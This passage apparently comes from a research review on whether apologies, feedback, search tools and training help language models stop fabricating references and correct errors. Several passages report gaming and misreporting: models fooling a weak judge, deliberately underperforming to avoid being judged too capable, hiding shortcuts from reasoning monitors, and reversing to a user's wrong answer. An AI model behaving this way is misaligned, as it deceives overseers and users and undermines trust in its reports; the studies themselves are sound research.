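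In a typical case, ChatGPT marked three of four statements as true and then gave the total as two. The student objected, ChatGPT apologised and changed the total to three, and the student thanked it. Ammari and colleagues call the satisfaction users get from this "repair gratification". The logs can't rule out that any link between apologies and later use arises simply because a student halfway through a long assignment will see more apologies this week and have more questions next week.

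An apology seems to help only when a correct fix comes with it. One student, debugging a loop in assembly code, kept writing that the fixes did not work while ChatGPT apologised and produced more of them. Ammari and colleagues report that when apologies recurred without a correct fix, students stopped coming back. These students could run their code and see it fail, but users have to look up a reference to find out that it is false, so an apology and a replacement reference may seem to have fixed the problem. Students' objections can also be wrong. In a 141-turn conversation, one student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times before settling on that answer.

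In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people a conversation in which a chatbot cites a paper on mindfulness and the user, Alice, replies that the paper does not seem to exist. Participants compared three replies: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation that the chatbot writes from patterns in its training data without checking, and an apology that focused on the time Alice might have wasted. Across three kinds of error, participants preferred the explanation overall, but they had no clear preference among the replies when the error was an invented citation.

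All three replies then recommended the same real paper, and Alice was satisfied. The researchers chose only errors that the chatbot could correct. That suits a study of preferences, but it excludes the main danger, which is a replacement as bad as the ones Emsley received. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented citation than after an error about the time of a restaurant booking.

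### The experiment that is missing

A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that adds or removes only the acknowledgement, keeps the rest of the conversation fixed, and counts later fabrications. We therefore don't know whether the difference between histories C and B is negative, zero or positive. Several studies come close to this design but depart from it in different ways.

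Krishna and colleagues varied the challenge and the apology together, and measured answers to multiple-choice questions. A small change to their design could isolate the effect of the apology. An experimenter could ask "Are you sure?" every time, begin the model's reply with either an apology or a neutral sentence, and let the model continue. To study repeated fabrication, the experimenter would also have to ask for references and count the fabricated ones both in that reply and in the reply to the next request.

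Ufeoshi and colleagues assigned apologies in one part of their study. They told the players about the last two rounds, and varied who had apologised in the earlier one independently of everything else. After defecting alone, Claude apologised in about 70% of games if both players had apologised in the earlier round, and in 23% if only Claude had. They do not report how the earlier apologies affected cooperation, but somebody could work this out from their public data.

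*Clarification Is Not Correction* also offers indirect evidence, from a small test of an instruction that asks for more than an acknowledgement. The model was told to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the work from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and a score for traces of the old interpretation fell from 0.100 to zero. The percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the paper doesn't present the instruction as a general solution. Still, "start again without that assumption" is a more promising prompt than "admit that you were wrong", because it tells the model what to do in its next answer.

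*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which has the tightest control over the history, studied why small models acting as agents repeat a command that has just failed. Replacing the text of the failed command with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 13.2, making it about half a million times less likely. With this change, the models never repeated the command exactly when they always chose their most probable text. Telling them not to repeat the command did not help, nor did an error message that named the argument they should have used.

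If references behave like commands, an apology that quotes the false title could lead the model to repeat it, at least in small models. A programmer could instead replace the title in the conversation history with a note that one suggested paper did not exist, but this would address only exact repeats.

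## Telling the model which statement is false

A user who objects to an answer often can't say exactly what is wrong. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, avoided this problem by giving four models a list of their own false statements and asking them to answer again.

The models answered 200 medical exam questions and 200 questions about patients' discharge notes, and checked 200 discharge summaries for unsupported statements. They had thinking turned off but gave reasons for each answer. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split those reasons into single claims and checked the ones about exam questions against a written explanation of the correct option and then, if necessary, against a collection of 346,691 medical passages. A claim counted as a contradiction if these sources refuted it, and as a fabrication if they neither supported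 nor refuted it. In the other two tasks, Gemma looked for claims that conflicted with the patient's documents.

Whenever the judge flagged any statements, the same model got the task again with a list of them. Each contradiction came with the passage that refuted it, and each fabrication with a note that neither source supported it. The prompt included an instruction not to repeat these errors. It left out the rest of the earlier answer and did not require the model to admit its errors.

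| Average share of claims, before → after | Contradiction | Fabrication | Conflict with patient's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% → 2.0% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 7.3% → 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% → 3.8% | 14.7% → 12.3% | 5.0% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% → 7.2% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% → 12.6% | 15.8% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 20.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini reduced contradictions by 53% and fabrications by 33%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced all three kinds of error by 16% to 31%. Qwen3-32B clearly improved only on contradictions, and chance could explain all of Llama's changes.

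In every model, contradictions fell by a larger proportion than fabrications. This is probably because the passage that refuted a false claim also helped the model correct it, while the note on a fabrication, like a user's objection that a paper does not exist, gave the model nothing to replace it with.

The prompt listed every flagged claim, so a model that dropped them all and added no new errors would have ended with a fabrication rate near zero. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was still two thirds of what it had been. Jang and colleagues don't report how much of the remainder was exact repeats and how much was new, but they do give such figures for pairs of statements that contradict each other. Llama's answers about discharge notes contained 17 such pairs. After the prompt pointed them out, the rewritten answers contained 6. But Llama also rewrote other answers that had contained no such pairs,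 and these now had 19, bringing the total to 25.

### How much the flags really helped

The researchers reran only the answers with flagged errors and counted the rest as unchanged, which makes any feedback look better than it is. Suppose each of 200 answers has a 50% chance of containing an error, whatever the prompt. About 100 will contain one. Rerunning only those will leave about 50 with errors, so the error rate will seem to halve even if the feedback does nothing. The bias is larger where fewer answers had flags, as with GPT-5.4-mini's answers about discharge notes, of which the researchers reran only 50. A control group that answered again without seeing the flags would have measured the bias. Llama's failure to improve is more striking because the bias should have made it look better.

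The fabrication rate is also an upper bound, because it includes true claims that the reference texts don't cover. Such claims are hard to classify. Two human annotators agreed on only 64% of a sample from the exam questions, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the flags must therefore have been wrong. Because the same judge scored the new answers, a model could improve its score by dropping true statements that the judge would reject.

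The study measured only the revised answer to the same question. It did not continue the conversation, so we can't tell whether the feedback would have reduced fabrication in a later answer.

### Finding an error and fixing it

In that experiment, the judge found the errors and the models only had to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding and fixing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" from an alphabetical list at the fourth step. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or recognized that there was none,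 in only 52.9% of solutions.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then had the model write a different step and continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when they restarted from a random step. Knowing the location helped a lot, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 was never told it had made a mistake, and the mistake was no longer in its context, so the method is closer to editing the conversation than to correcting the model within it.

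These models are old, but finding errors remained difficult for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had difficulty even when they could see the solution. More recent models are much better at recognising false references, at least in controlled tests. In one such test, GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of fake citations and rejected none of the 3,586 genuine ones, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. If models can also recognise false references that they generated themselves, finding the error may no longer be the main obstacle to self-correction.

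### Giving the model search results

A search engine can reveal an error and sometimes also supply the correction. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built a method on this. The model answers a question, searches Google to check its answer, reads a short extract from the top result, writes a criticism and revises the answer. It repeats this up to three times and stops early if the answer no longer changes. The researchers also ran a version in which the model made up its own evidence instead of searching. These are ChatGPT's results on 500 questions from each of three sets:

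| Correct answers | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Revised without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Revised with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Revised with search, only if wrong | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the search. Without it, ChatGPT gained little, and an older OpenAI model did slightly worse on two of the three sets, much as in other tests of intrinsic self-correction. For the last row, the experimenters used the answer key so that only wrong answers were revised. The gap of 4 to 8 points between the last two rows suggests that ChatGPT changed some right answers to wrong ones even when it had search results.

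These questions have short answers that a web page is likely to contain, whereas a search for an invented paper cannot find it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested something closer to that second case by giving three models a tool for checking the links they cited. If a page did not exist, the tool looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there was no copy, the tool reported the link as probably invented, and the model could then drop or replace it.

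On 435 questions, the share of links that led nowhere fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These reductions are large, even though the true final rates are probably somewhat higher. Elsewhere the paper lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead or probably invented. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, and about a ninth of those the researchers sampled were dead.

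Part of the reason may be that a model can leave out a bad link. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in the main part of the study, without the tool, and 11.1 with it, though the set-ups also differed in other ways. Users are probably better off with fewer sources if they can open nearly all of them. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, which was the more common error in HalluHard when models could search.

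A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. In this preliminary trial, 48 invented links persisted over as many as 14 rounds of correction. The model repeated them exactly despite specific feedback, so identifying an error for a model doesn't always stop it from repeating the error.

Feedback works well for correcting the details of real papers, because a database contains the right answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Of the entries, 50.9% were entirely correct, rising to 78.3% after the models revised them using a database record. The models introduced errors into 0.8% of what had been correct, compared with 4.8% when they looked up the record themselves while writing the entry.

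The experiment makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same lookup tool to help build their answer key. Revision fully corrected 57.9% of the entries with only one or two wrong details, but just 2 of the 14 entries that described a different paper altogether. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still corrupt the data while processing it.

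### Asking for a second look at overconfident advice

A much vaguer prompt can be enough if the model already has the knowledge it needs. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models business statistics that did not show cause and effect. In one scenario, companies that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents to cut meetings. The user wanted management advice. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific reason for doubt, such as another possible cause.

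After the model gave its advice, the user wrote, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Each model went through this exchange 60 times.

| Cautious replies | First advice | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7% | 73.3% |

As Okumura points out, the prompt arrived while the first answer was still in the context, so the experiment can't separate the prompt's effect from that of the conversation history. The first answer might have given the model something definite to criticise, or it might have made the model less likely to change its answer. To find out, an experimenter would have to put the request for advice and the instruction together in a new conversation and compare the results.

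In another part of the study, the models got the same statistics in a new conversation, with a request to examine them academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 91.7% to 100% of their replies were cautious. So they could be cautious without first making a mistake, though this version also left out the request for advice.

The prompt named the subject the researcher scored the reply on, so some improvement was almost certain. The experiment also ended with that reply, and the models might have been just as overconfident as before if the user had asked for advice on a second set of statistics. The study measured caution rather than fabrication, and the models could supply caution from what they already knew.

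### A rule given in advance

A developer can tell a model beforehand what not to write, instead of correcting it afterwards. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) tested this on invented autobiography. When users described personal experiences and invited the model to respond in kind, a thinking model made up a past that included pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. These inventions appeared in its written reasoning on 39% of turns and in its replies on 36%. The rate was still 22% when the instructions described the model as a plain assistant, so role play was not the only cause.

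Telling the model that it had no personal past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule, added as a placebo, did not have this effect, so the content of the instruction mattered. Chen did not test the same instruction after the model had invented a past, so we can't tell how much the timing mattered.

"Do not invent references" is much harder for a language model to follow than a rule against claiming a childhood. A model has no childhood, so any claim to one is false, and the model only has to recognise that kind of statement. With references, it has to distinguish real ones from invented ones. A model that leaves out every doubtful reference will lose some real ones, whereas it can leave out a life story without withholding anything true and still respond kindly.

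The rule about references is also in tension with the user's request. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found no formal citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for any, so all the fabricated citations in that audit came from prompts that explicitly asked for citations. A user who asks for five papers and adds "do not invent any" may be asking for two things the model cannot do together. Stated penalties had a similar limit in tests by Kalai and colleagues, where the models guessed less but still too often.

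"Give no references" would be as easy to follow as the rule about a personal past, but useless to someone who needs sources. A better rule is "cite only pages you have opened in this conversation", because the model can check its citations against its context without remembering the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest going further and restricting models to links they have visited, so that avoiding invented links would no longer depend on the model following an instruction.

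## Training a model to correct itself

A model may not follow an instruction such as "cite only pages you have opened," but training can change how it responds to the same prompt. Nam and colleagues trained small models on planted errors. The models learned to resist those errors but improved less when the mistakes were their own.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 competition mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the error, if any. The prompt was the same for right and wrong solutions. Accuracy fell from 52.6% before the prompt to 41.4% after it.

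### Learning from examples of corrections

The researchers first trained the model to imitate good corrections. One training set contained the model's own revisions that turned a wrong solution into a right one. Another paired wrong solutions with right ones for the same problem. The table compares these attempts with SCoRe, the method the researchers developed afterwards. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

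| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Paired solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired solutions, plus right ones left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The successful revisions in the training data all changed the answer, which may be why the model kept changing right answers. When the training data combined the paired solutions with examples of right answers left unchanged, the model's second attempt no longer corrected wrong answers or made right ones wrong.

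Kumar and colleagues identify two problems. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made. It became better at correcting a fixed set of old solutions and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, a model can do well on the training problems without learning to correct anything, by giving its best first answer and leaving it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved the first problem but not the second.

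### A reward for improving

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts move away from those of the original model. The model therefore can't raise its score by giving better first answers, and has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

reward for the second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

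Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 points for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer and 0 for staying wrong, and it loses 2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. When the first attempt's reward is added, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points, while two right answers earn 2. The bonus could therefore encourage the model to make deliberate mistakes in its first attempt, but there is little sign that it did, since first-attempt accuracy in mathematics rose.

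In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got the correct answer, 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe training improved the change in mathematics accuracy between a model's first and second attempts by 15.6 percentage points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong first answers. Corrections mattered more in coding. On HumanEval, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, while the model without that training went from 53.7% to 56.7%.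 The SCoRe model had trained on a different set of Python problems, so the skill transferred to at least one other set.

Combining SCoRe's self-correction with voting also did better than voting alone. With 32 responses per mathematics problem, voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. The debate method tested by Huang and colleagues had not beaten voting alone in this kind of comparison.

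SCoRe needs the right answers during training but not afterwards. For references, a bibliographic database could supply some of those answers. Kumar and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and code, and only on a second attempt at the same problem, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way would fabricate less when asked something new.

### The same error in the user's message

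A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When "The answer is 3" appeared as the model's own reply to 1 + 1, the model stopped without correcting it, but when the same sentence appeared in the user's message, the model corrected the answer to 2.

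Tsui calls the gap a *blind spot* and defines it as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | same error in the user's message)

A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without thinking was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The errors ranged from trivial ones to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

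Authorship may not explain the whole gap. The model can respond to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but it has to correct an error in its own reply while still writing that reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of authorship.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised that to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached with thinking turned on. The word isn't an admission of error, but reconsidering is the natural way to continue after it.

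However, every test item contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as "Are you sure?" often does. The word also has to appear inside the model's reply, so programmers can use it only if the service lets them write the start of a reply. Most commercial models did not allow this, so Tsui tested mainly open ones.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Five common collections of example conversations contained hardly any words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", with a median of zero per example. In two collections written by thinking models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so it had probably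 learned a general habit of reconsidering.

This habit can help only if the model knows enough to notice the error. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own in mathematics and on factual questions, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, as is usual with an invented reference. The large gap for planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many fabrications "Wait" would catch.

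### Where thinking models recover

Thinking models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and in the running-sum experiments they resisted planted errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues examined how thinking models handle their own errors in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026). They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and had GPT-4o label the failures in each model's written reasoning. The *recovery rate* is how often a response with at least one failure still ends in the right answer.

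| Test | Thinking models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| Academic subjects with images (MMMU) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| Logical arguments (LogiQA2) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered two to three times as often on the first three tests, about as often on the next two, and less than half as often on logical arguments. Even on MMLU-Pro, where many questions depend on stored knowledge, they recovered from only about one failure in six.

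In some of these cases, a model could "recover" without noticing or correcting anything, because the list of failures includes skipping necessary steps and reaching a right answer by luck. This may explain much of the LogiQA2 result, because the other models took shortcuts there in 34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3% for thinking models, and the shortcuts often led to the right answer.

Thinking models visibly corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, depending on the test, and other models did so in 3–15%. Harder questions may lead to both more corrections and more wrong answers, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight responses to the same mathematics problem. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 27 points higher in responses that contained a self-correction when thinking was turned on, and 8 points higher when it was off. Statements of uncertainty, such as "I may be wrong", are also far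 more common in thinking models, but they made almost no difference to accuracy with thinking on.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

Developers can also train a model to admit its failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a *confession* after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then admits it therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for the confession.

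In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" but gets the counts wrong. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet this requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of the cases in which it misbehaved.

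Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a hard programming task gives the model a 10% chance of finding an honest solution and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. But a model that knows how it cheated can easily show this in a confession, and if the judge accepts such a confession more than half the time, confessing is more likely to be rewarded than trying to fool the judge again. In a follow-up with an improved version of the training, the model became more likely on most tests to report misbehaviour as a failure. It got worse on one, which tested whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid being judged too capable to release.

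Confessions disclosed faults but did not improve the answers. OpenAI writes that "they do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." In an experiment with a weak judge, the model learned to fool the judge with answers that became less accurate, while its confessions became more accurate. Neither account measures how leaving the confession in the context affects the next answer.

Confessions mostly failed when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. That limits their value for references, because a model that has mistaken an invented paper for a real one has not detected any error to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, so training in admitting mistakes can carry over to new subjects, but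 this doesn't show that the models made fewer mistakes.

How often a model admits its errors can vary almost at random when training does not reward admission. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small Qwen model to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it further with rewards only for solving the puzzle. Across 20 repeats of this further training, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another test, a change that affected only tiny rounding differences in the computation moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%. Discouraging the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts roughly halved the spread between runs. Some other model families did not vary this much, but where such variation occurs, equally accurate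 models can differ greatly in how often they admit an error.

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can widen the gap between what the model admits and what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run with this pressure, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

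### Training on invented facts

Recent methods for training self-correction still often target reasoning. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), for example, trains a model that has just written a wrong step to prefer a corrected step over its usual continuation. Training a model to correct invented facts is harder because someone has to check each claim, often by searching the web.

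In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim it had just written was false. A larger model with web search labelled the claims used to train the probes. When a probe flagged a claim in a long answer by Gemma 3 12B, the software prompted Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and reinforcement learning rewarded good retractions and corrections. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much as web searches would have.

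The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model wrote fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections in the text reduced later false claims | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolved flagged claims | 13 |

The 35 points are the closest result in the literature on training to an effect of correction on later fabrication. After the software inserted a retraction or correction into the answer, the model wrote fewer false claims in the rest of it. Much of this didn't depend on training Gemma. With the same monitoring and insertions, the original model's total reduction was about as large as the trained model's without insertions (31%).

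However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of admitting an error, because the inserted text also deleted the false claim and sometimes added a correct fact. The probes also identified where the model should look, which an ordinary request to check an answer does not do. The effect was measured within a single long answer, so we can't tell whether it would last into the next reply.

The reduction did not come mainly from the model writing less. The trained model averaged 59.1 checkable claims per answer with insertions and 63.4 without them, compared with 63.6 for the original model. This comparison matters because models trained to avoid hallucination can learn to give less information instead, as *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports. The same study found that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward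 and did not harm its other abilities.

The system still missed many fabrications, as the probes caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The probes were also better than the model's own written judgement at choosing among possible corrections, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 to choose from. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's internal activity contains information about its errors that doesn't appear in its answers when it is asked about them. If so, prompting a model to check itself will miss some errors that training or monitoring could catch.

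Better self-correction on checkable tasks therefore doesn't automatically reduce invented facts, though training aimed at facts can help. A limited search found no 2026 study that trained a model on conversations with corrections and then counted fabrications in its later replies. Researchers could adapt SCoRe for this by asking the model for a different reference on its second attempt. The model could get a point for a real paper, nothing for "I don't know of one", and a penalty for an invented paper, so that it could no longer gain anything by apologising and guessing again.
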